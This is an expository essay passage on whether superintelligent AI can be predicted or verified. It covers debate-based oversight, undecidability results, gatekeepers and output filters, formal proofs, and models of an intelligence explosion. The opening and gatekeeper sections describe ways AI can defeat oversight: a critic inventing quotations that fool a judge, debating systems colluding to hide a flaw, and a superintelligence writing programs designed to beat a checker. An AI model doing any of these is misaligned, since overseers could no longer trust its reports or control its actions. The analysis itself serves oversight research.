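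The method worked only because the researchers restricted the critic. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

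Kenton and colleagues warn that the judge was similar to the model it supervised, and that people supervising a superhuman AI might fail in different ways. Many decisions about a village's power supply also lack the definite answers that mathematics has. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns.

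True statements can also mislead a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can lead to the correct verdict, with every statement accurate, and still influence the judge through what the debaters choose to mention and how they present it. The engineers might correctly conclude that a battery meets its price target but also get the impression that it is safe, because both systems kept mentioning its low operating temperature.

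If the company's system has to defend its recipe against a critic, the engineers can check many of the critic's objections themselves. For example, they can test a claim that the casing cracks at 50°C by heating one. They would have more trouble with an objection that depends on physics they don't know, and would hear no objection if the critic also missed the flaw. Engels and colleagues add that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case the critic could find the flaw and not report it.

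## What computability theory proves about prediction

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can always determine correctly from an AI system's code whether that system would harm people. Such a program would be a much better safeguard than debate, which depends on a judge who may be wrong. The proof builds on a theorem Turing published in 1936, and it concerns a harder task than the one the battery company faces.

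### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is 1,369 stops at 37. A program that looks for a whole number whose square ends in 7 never stops, because squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9. This argument proves that the second program never stops, which nobody could learn by watching it, since a program that has run for a year might still stop a second later.

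The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written a checker, H, that always got this right. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input and follows three steps:

1. Use H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
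2. If H's answer is "stops", loop forever.
3. If H's answer is "runs forever", stop.

Now suppose Contrary is given its own code. If H's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. H is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, meaning no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case.

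A superintelligence could not build H either, because it is a physical machine. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that an ordinary computer with enough time could simulate any known physical process, even a quantum computer.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. Any yes-or-no question about what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. One example from Alfonseca and colleagues is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should.

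Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that it is easy to decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this limit when they apply the theorem to whether a machine displays superintelligence. The theorem treats two programs as the same if they give the same answers, even if one takes a second and the other takes a billion years, but few people would call the slower one superintelligent. Fox also disputes this use of the theorem and concludes that it does not in general show that traits such as being intelligent, moral or contained are undecidable.

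### From halting to harm

The main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2021, doesn't need Rice's theorem. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm with two instructions:

1. Run T on I in isolation, so that nothing T does can hurt anyone.
2. Do something that harms people.

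HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. If T is the program that looks for a square ending in 7, it never stops, so HaltHarm is harmless even if its second instruction is to poison a well. Anyone could therefore find out whether T stops by giving HaltHarm's code to the harm checker, without running HaltHarm. This would solve the halting problem for every T and every I, which is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist.

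Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but this depends on their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it act in all other cases. A company could prevent harm by refusing to run any program it could not prove harmless. This policy would fail their definition because it would also block many harmless programs, including one that might have designed a good battery.

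### Every program or one program

Turing's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but the battery company wants to know about the one system it has built. For a single program with a single input, the question is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "harmful" or one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer. The engineers may not know which one does. They lack a proof about their own system, but the theorem does not show that they can't find one.

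*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it applies Rice's theorem to checks that AI systems are "aligned" and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total". That conclusion is true of a tool that has to judge arbitrary programs, but a proof about one program can cover everything that program will ever do, as the argument about last digits does.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. If a system will carry out any program it receives, including HaltHarm, which runs another program and does harm if that program halts, then no algorithm can decide for every input whether that system will do harm. But being able to run any program is different from acting on the result. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but if it is connected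 only to a screen, nobody has to solve the halting problem to know that it will not buy anything online.

### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues use an example about Turing machines to show how hard such questions are in practice. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a short table of rules for each of its states. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most symbols on the tape, among all machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states.

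In 2016 mathematicians knew the busy beavers only up to four states. The best known five-state machine, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols and stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they would.

An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024 and used the program Coq to check its proof. No five-state machine that stops on a blank tape runs longer than the one from 1989. There are 24^10, or about 63 trillion, five-state machines, because each has ten rules with 24 options per rule. Anyone can now find out whether one of them stops on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps, because a machine that has not stopped by then never will.

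The halting problem is undecidable in general, but people have solved it for the 63 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols. They used a collection of methods, each of which works on some machines and fails on others. The six-state case was still open in 2025, and determining whether some six-state machines halt resembles unsolved problems in number theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence is harder still to judge because it has far more states, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. A program with a million lines that all print "hello" is easier to judge than some machines with six states. Programs are easier to judge when they have structure that people can reason about, and a designer can try to build that in. Current AI systems have little of it, because the training process sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

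### What a gatekeeper can confirm

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. A program must never open a certain safe, and the gatekeeper accepts only evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. If a program would break this rule, the number of steps it takes to open the safe is such evidence. But no checkable form of evidence covers all the programs that never open the safe.

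Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10^18, so the program passes any realistic test. It will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. So even a short program can be too hard for anyone to predict, although this one is hard because someone built an unsolved problem into it.

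For some rules, evidence can't prove either that a program complies or that it doesn't. One example is the rule that a program must eventually answer every customer. A good record so far doesn't prove that the next customer will get an answer, and a customer who has waited a year might still get one tomorrow.

Prediction is possible when there is a deadline. To find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour, the gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a variant of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", so any verdict that arrives before the deadline is wrong.

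A similar argument shows that a checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges if it must be right about all of them. This matters for a company that wants a small, simple program to oversee a very large one. But neither limit applies if the checker may answer "don't know", as with the test for simulated people that clears only definite nonpersons.

In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle rarely arose, but it did arise with programs written to defeat the checker. Its rarity is less reassuring if a superintelligence writes the programs, since it might produce the rare kind on purpose. But a gatekeeper that lets a program run only if the program has a valid proof of safety would refuse these programs, however cleverly they were written.

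### Systems that always stop

If designers can't check arbitrary systems, they can build systems that are easier to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that every system built this way has it too. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a network with 100 layers also does a fixed number and always stops.

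Stopping is an unusually convenient property because two programs that each stop will also stop when run one after the other. Harmlessness does not combine as reliably, since two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together.

Once a system is certain to stop, designers can in principle test it on every possible input. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L cases:

| Input length | Number of cases | Time at a billion cases per second |
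|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve letters of ordinary text, and the battery company's request is longer. Melo and colleagues call this approach intractable. They suggest checking whole regions of inputs where the network's output follows a simple formula, but a large network can have an enormous number of these regions.

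The same is true of real computers in general. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input and has not stopped after 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any physical machine. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

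Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is an output filter. A second program, the judge, approves or rejects each output the model computes. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a fixed fallback that the judge is known to approve, such as "no recommendation". Everything that leaves the system then has the judge's approval, and nobody has to understand the model. The filter requires only that the model and the judge both stop.

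The filter still depends on a correct judge. If the company's judge doesn't check fire safety, the filter will pass the battery without a fire barrier, much as the simulated robot's filter passed unsafe movements that its simulator had rated as safe. Melo and colleagues accept this and say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

A judge that looks at outputs one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Developers force a language model to stop after a fixed number of words, but many then run the model in a loop as an agent, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that shuts the whole agent down after a set number of steps, and they suggest 2^80 as a tractable limit. A computer that did a billion billion steps a second would reach that limit in two weeks.

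A preset limit on the search undoes the second step of the four-step argument, which assumes there is none. It makes questions about what the program will do decidable, though answering them can still take far too much computation. The limit stops the program but not the effects of what it has already done. For example, the company's system may have ordered a year's supply of lithium before it shuts down.

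### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem, because a guarantee would have to hold for every possible finite configuration of hardware, not just for one machine. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether claims of this kind are true.

The theorem is about finite structures, which are limited numbers of objects together with the relations between them, such as five villages and the power lines that connect them. The sentence "every village has a line to another village" is true in some of these structures and false in others. Other sentences are true in all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list exactly these sentences, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is one of them.

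The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence that describes a run from start to stop, including the contents of the memory at each step. A finite structure can match this description only if the program stops. An algorithm that could decide which sentences are true in every finite structure could determine whether any finite structure matches the description, and so whether the program stops.

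This limit does not apply to someone verifying one machine, because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed structure is safe. Some claims about all finite structures can also be proved. For example, every finite queue has a last person, since a queue in which everyone had someone behind them would never end. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method for deciding every such claim, but the company needs to prove only one.

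Gumbau Mezquita's other two objections are stronger. One is that a problem can be decidable by exhaustive search and still be infeasible to solve, as with chess, which has a finite but enormous number of positions. In the worst case, checking a fixed system is about as hard as solving such games. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be fast, always right, and always able to reach a verdict. This does constrain the company, but it can still use a verifier that is fast and always right if it accepts that the verifier will sometimes return no verdict. The other objection is that when a system modifies itself, a proof about the old version may not apply to the new one.

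### Processes without a shortcut

The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 without a million additions. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its result is to go through essentially all the steps. If a superintelligence's search were irreducible, designers who could not repeat the search could not compute its exact result. It is usually very hard to prove that a particular process has no shortcut. Pérez-Acle's result about deadlines proves only the weaker claim that no single shortcut works for all programs.

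Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) use "irreducible" more loosely in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, to mean behaviour that nobody can reduce to understandable principles in order to control it. They argue that any AI with general intelligence must be able to perform any computation, and that its behaviour is therefore irreducible and full alignment impossible. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because a laptop can also perform any computation and people can still predict what its calculator will show.

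Even irreducible processes can have predictable features. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 with cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. Under rule 146, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white now and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look irregular.

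A forecaster can divide the row into blocks of three cells, look at it only after every third step, and note which blocks are completely black. A block is completely black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all completely black at the previous look, so the forecaster can predict the black blocks without simulating any cells. If the row starts with ten adjacent black blocks and no others, there will be eight at the next look, then six, four, two and, after 15 steps, none. No block will be completely black at any later look, whatever the individual cells do.

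Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining and found simplified descriptions of this kind for most of the 256 simplest automata. At least one of these automata can carry out any computation, given the right starting row of cells. Questions about its exact future are therefore undecidable in general, but some of its large-scale features are still predictable.

Some features of a search that designers cannot repeat may also be predictable, but nobody can choose which ones. The black blocks give very little information about the colour of one particular cell, and the battery company might care about one particular well.

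### Proofs about real software

In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, was available only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. Verification had usually taken experts years of work.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are software that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted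 the existing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that the software met them.

The proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They were checked by Rocq, formerly called Coq, which also checked the busy beaver proof.

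These guarantees hold for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so by the 2^L calculation it would be impossible to check them one by one. A proof can cover them all without doing so. For instance, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

OpenNET reports that the work also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its reserved memory.

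Rice's theorem still applies here. No method could have produced a proof for every possible library, but Claude only needed proofs for 123 real ones, written by people who wanted them to work. The proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the full run of a Linux program on x86, a more widely used type of processor that is harder to model.

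A proof guarantees nothing about parts of a system that its formal model leaves out. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how tests on a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime. The program ran on this runtime, but the proof did not cover it.

### Why "harmless" is harder to prove

The same definition of a crash applies to any program, so it works for all 123 libraries. Logic bugs are harder to define. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that in these bugs, software breaks the unwritten rules about how it is supposed to work, and automated tools rarely detect them. If the battery's software sends one household's bill to another, nothing crashes, so recognizing the error requires someone who knows whose bill it was.

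Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that no formal method, including the specification language TLA+, can prove a property that nobody has written as a formula. Programmers who cannot define a bird, for example, cannot prove that their app recognizes birds. Harm is even harder to define, and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that harm is a single labelled instruction. The instruction "use solvent B" in a battery recipe has no such label, and following it may be harmless in one village but poison the wells in the next.

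Harm usually also involves a comparison, since people are harmed if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wayne explains that TLA+ properties have to be true of each run of a system taken separately. Showing that a phone uses less power in its energy-saving mode requires comparing two runs, which TLA+ can express only through workarounds. A proof that the battery leaves the villagers no worse off would have to compare a future with the battery to one without it.

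Both futures would have to come from a model of the world. A processor has a published manual that specifies what each instruction does, but no manual exists for groundwater, lithium markets or village politics. If the model omits groundwater, a proof that the battery is harmless can be correct in every step even if solvent leaks into the wells. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models, even in ordinary software. A superintelligence might produce proofs with almost no effort, but the company would still have to decide what to prove.

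The company can still get useful guarantees by proving something narrower. Suppose every purchase has to go through a small payment program that adds up the month's orders and rejects any that would take the total above $10,000. This program is an output filter that only has to do arithmetic. The engineers could prove that it never exceeds the limit, whatever the superintelligence sends it, without knowing how the superintelligence works. As long as the system has no other way to pay, they can predict the most it will spend in a year. They still can't predict what it will buy, and the limit allows it to buy a lot of solvent.

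## Unpredictability and the intelligence explosion

A proof about the payment program protects the battery company only while that program is unchanged. A superintelligence might modify itself by changing its own code, weights or instructions, or by building its successor. The company would then have to predict a system that does not exist yet and that none of its engineers designed.

I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger.

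### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, the novelist who could not write a story about a mind cleverer than his own, drew a conclusion about prediction from Good's argument. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) starts with a claim about thought experiments. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which works through trial in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations much faster still to break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the other animals.

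He called this break the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers, he wrote, already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not imagine. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human mind but faster. If it runs a million times faster than its keepers, it gets nearly two years of thinking for each minute of theirs. They could not keep up, but with enough time they could follow its reasoning afterwards. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and people might be just as unable to reach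 the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

Nick Bostrom and Michael Nielsen both replied to Vinge in 1998. Bostrom pointed out that "unknowable" is much stronger than "hard to know". If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to build the first superintelligence one way rather than another. Yet Vinge wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, which is worth doing only if they have some idea of what will follow.

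Bostrom thought the values of whoever builds the system would be the best guide to the outcome. Only a few sets of values are likely to be influential at the time, and each would pull the world toward a different end state, so a forecaster could at least list the candidates. If several superintelligences competed, forecasters could also use economics to predict some of their behavior, such as that they would probably not give away scarce energy. But Bostrom assumed that the builders make no serious mistake when they give the system its values. The controller that aims at an empty outage log shows how easily builders could make one. He also accepted that someone might know what a superintelligence values without being able to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy those values.

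Nielsen treated predictability as a matter of degree. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Physics offers firmer predictions. According to special relativity, a faster-than-light signal would make it possible to send messages into the past, so even a superintelligence probably cannot send signals faster than light. People also keep discovering new limits. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Those matter most to the villagers, because the laws of physics allow both a village with cheap electricity and one with poisoned wells.

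Later in 1998 Vinge summed up his claim more mildly, saying that progress would become qualitatively less understandable than in the past. That is much easier to defend than the idea of an opaque wall beyond which nothing can be foreseen.

### An explosion can be predictable

Good's claim about how fast machines improve can be true without Vinge's claim about what people can foresee, and vice versa. Suppose a program sorts lists of numbers and keeps rewriting itself to sort faster, using the time it saves to look for the next improvement. It might get faster at an explosive rate for a while, but anyone could predict its output, because a list of numbers has only one correct order. Turing's small program for the Manchester computer never improved, yet it was very hard to predict from its replies. A superintelligence that never changed itself could also surprise its designers, so an argument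 against the intelligence explosion does not refute the four-step argument.

An intelligence explosion would still make prediction harder. New versions would arrive faster than engineers could study them, which was Wiener's worry, and the gap in ability between the forecaster and the system would widen. The system's goal could also change with each new version.

Unpredictability can in turn contribute to an intelligence explosion, because an unforeseen discovery might suddenly make AI research much more productive, though an unforeseen obstacle could slow research just as suddenly. If designers cannot tell in advance which discoveries matter, they may also not notice an explosion until it is well under way.

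### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose steps can be checked. In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

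Each of Chalmers's premises has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later step, so his conclusion is much weaker than a prediction of an explosion within days.

To get from human-level AI to something better, people need a method they can extend. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because improving how people have sex does not make their children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, reaching human-level AI looks far more likely.

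The last premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He explains that this could fail if, for example, a 10% improvement lets a system design a successor only 5% better, which designs one only 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but even an endless series never gets more than about 21% beyond its starting point.

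Chalmers also shows that the argument does not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. Some ability has to amplify itself, as programming ability might, and other abilities will explode only if they increase with it. This distinction helps with forecasting. If the battery system became a much better programmer, the company could expect better control software, but it would need a separate reason to expect better judgement about groundwater.

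The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for the proportionality thesis is very thin. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he notes that Chalmers supports it with one historical comparison, between Turing, who designed a computer, and the average person, who designed nothing important. Even if a small difference in ability had a large effect in that case, it was at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

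### How the doublings add up

A simple model shows how much depends on whether returns hold up. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q is below 1, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

12 + 12q + 12q² + … = 12 / (1 − q) months

Suppose capability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q = 0.8, the total time for all the doublings converges to 60 months, and if q = 0.9, it converges to 120 months. If q = 1, capability doubles every year indefinitely. If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

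| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Month when capability reaches 32 times the start | About 1,000 times | About a million times | Month when the doublings converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 54 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 78 | 105 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 120 | 240 | never |
| 1.1 | 73 | 191 | 687 | never |

The timing of an explosion can therefore be hard to predict even for someone who knows the model is right. The second doubling takes 9.6 months if q is 0.8 and 10.8 months if it is 0.9. The predicted dates of the explosion for these two values are five years apart, so a forecaster would have to measure a difference of about five weeks correctly to know which date to expect.

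Older versions of the model are more dramatic. Chalmers quotes one that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. According to Thorstad, intelligence in a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

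No physical machine can become infinitely capable, so any model that predicts infinite capability by a certain date must fail before then. Thorstad cites the precedent of world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. The laws of physics guarantee that an intelligence explosion would end too, but not that it would end soon. As Chalmers points out, human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

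### What decides the ratio

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their capability doubles the amount of research they do per month. If the next doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, it takes half the time, so q, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, is 0.5. But the easiest discoveries usually come first. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the one before, q is 1.6/2 = 0.8. If it needs 1.8 times as much, q is 0.9, and if it needs more than twice as much, progress slows down.

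Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first, and argues that it gets harder no matter who is fishing. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research behind it became 18 times less productive. The industry made up for this with far more people and money. Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, but diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Each doubling can need more research than the last and still take less time if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough.

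Economists measure this balance with r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the simple model, these correspond to values of q of about 0.89 and 0.72. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range once AI did all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The data are limited, though, and come from research done by people.

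Limited computing power might hold back an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers have to test their ideas and large experiments need many chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether research labour can replace computing power, and its two models gave opposite answers. In the main model, labour is a good substitute, so an explosion could go ahead. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour is almost no substitute. If a company's computers can run 100 large experiments a month, a million AI researchers will still get only 100 results, although they may choose the experiments better.

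This is Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applied to AI research. The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large system. Chan and colleagues say that extrapolating from very small scales already works in some cases, but that nobody has enough data to settle the question.

Some steps also take a fixed time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose that q is 0.8 but that no doubling can take less than three months. The limit first applies to the eighth doubling, which starts in about month 47, and from then on capability doubles every three months. In month 60 it is about 2,000 times its starting level instead of infinite. Such a bottleneck would prevent a mathematical singularity but still leave the engineers very little time to study each version.

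### Approving a smarter successor

By Vinge's principle, a system that designs a smarter successor cannot know exactly what the successor will do. It therefore has to approve the successor on more general grounds, just as Deep Blue's programmers could trust the program to try to win without knowing which moves it would make. Researchers at MIRI call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and have studied it mostly with idealized agents that act only on what they can prove.

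Suppose the battery system reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it argues: "My successor will do only what T proves to be safe. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe. So everything my successor does will be safe."

T cannot prove the seemingly harmless middle step unless T is useless for judging safety. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. So if T could prove, for every action, "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe", T would prove that every action is safe.

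The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let C be the sentence "If T proves C, then drinking the electrolyte is safe." If T trusts its own safety proofs, it can reason like this:

1. Suppose T proves C. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves C. From these two facts, T proves that drinking the electrolyte is safe.
2. T trusts its safety proofs, so in that case drinking the electrolyte really is safe.
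3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if T proves C, then drinking the electrolyte is safe. That is exactly what C says, so T has proved C.
4. Since T has proved C, step 1 applies, and T proves that drinking the electrolyte is safe.

Nothing in this argument involves chemistry, so it would work equally well for drinking solvent.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle to "tiling agents", which are agents that approve successors of the same basic design, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker theory. If the agent adds to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the new, stronger theory. With 50 such layers, a line of agents could approve 50 successors in a row, each with one layer fewer than its designer. The last could approve no successor,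 and each would be able to prove slightly less than its designer, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways for every successor to keep the same theory, but these had drawbacks. In one, the agent proves only that its line of successors will be safe for some unspecified number of further steps. Another approach uses probability instead of proof. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed for logical uncertainty learns to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, it comes to assign the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because the trust is not absolute. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs would still need a reason to trust its goals.

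In practice, developers test new versions instead of proving things about them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is an improvement. Chalmers noted large practical obstacles to building one. The later Darwin Gödel Machine is named after it but scores each new version on programming problems instead. Those scores are easy to obtain, but they measure only the abilities that the problems test.

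Löb's theorem is a smaller problem for the battery company than for these idealized agents, because the company does not need to trust everything a successor might prove. If every version must buy its materials through the same payment program, and no version can alter that program, the $10,000 limit holds for all of them. The proof is about the payment program and does not rely on any version's reasoning.

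### Whether safety survives a rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns the current program into the next one. He argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can always decide whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself.

It is plausible that no algorithm can always tell whether an AI system will stay safe after an update. Suppose the current version only prints "no recommendation", which is safe, and the update replaces it with HaltHarm, a program that does harm exactly when some other program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether safety survives an update would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

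The result covers all programs and all updates, so, like the theorems about fixed programs, it doesn't prevent the company from proving something about one kind of update. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behavior can be certified as lastingly safe. The payment program is a counterexample to the broadest reading of that claim, because the system behind it can change completely while the spending limit remains certain. He would answer that such a system has given up some of its generality. That is true, but the guarantee may be worth the loss.

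He also argues that one general AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. This argument applies to a supervisor that has to judge everything the system might become, but not when the system has to supply evidence that something simpler can check. The proof checker Lean is a far simpler program than the AI models whose proofs it checks, and it does not need another AI to supervise it.

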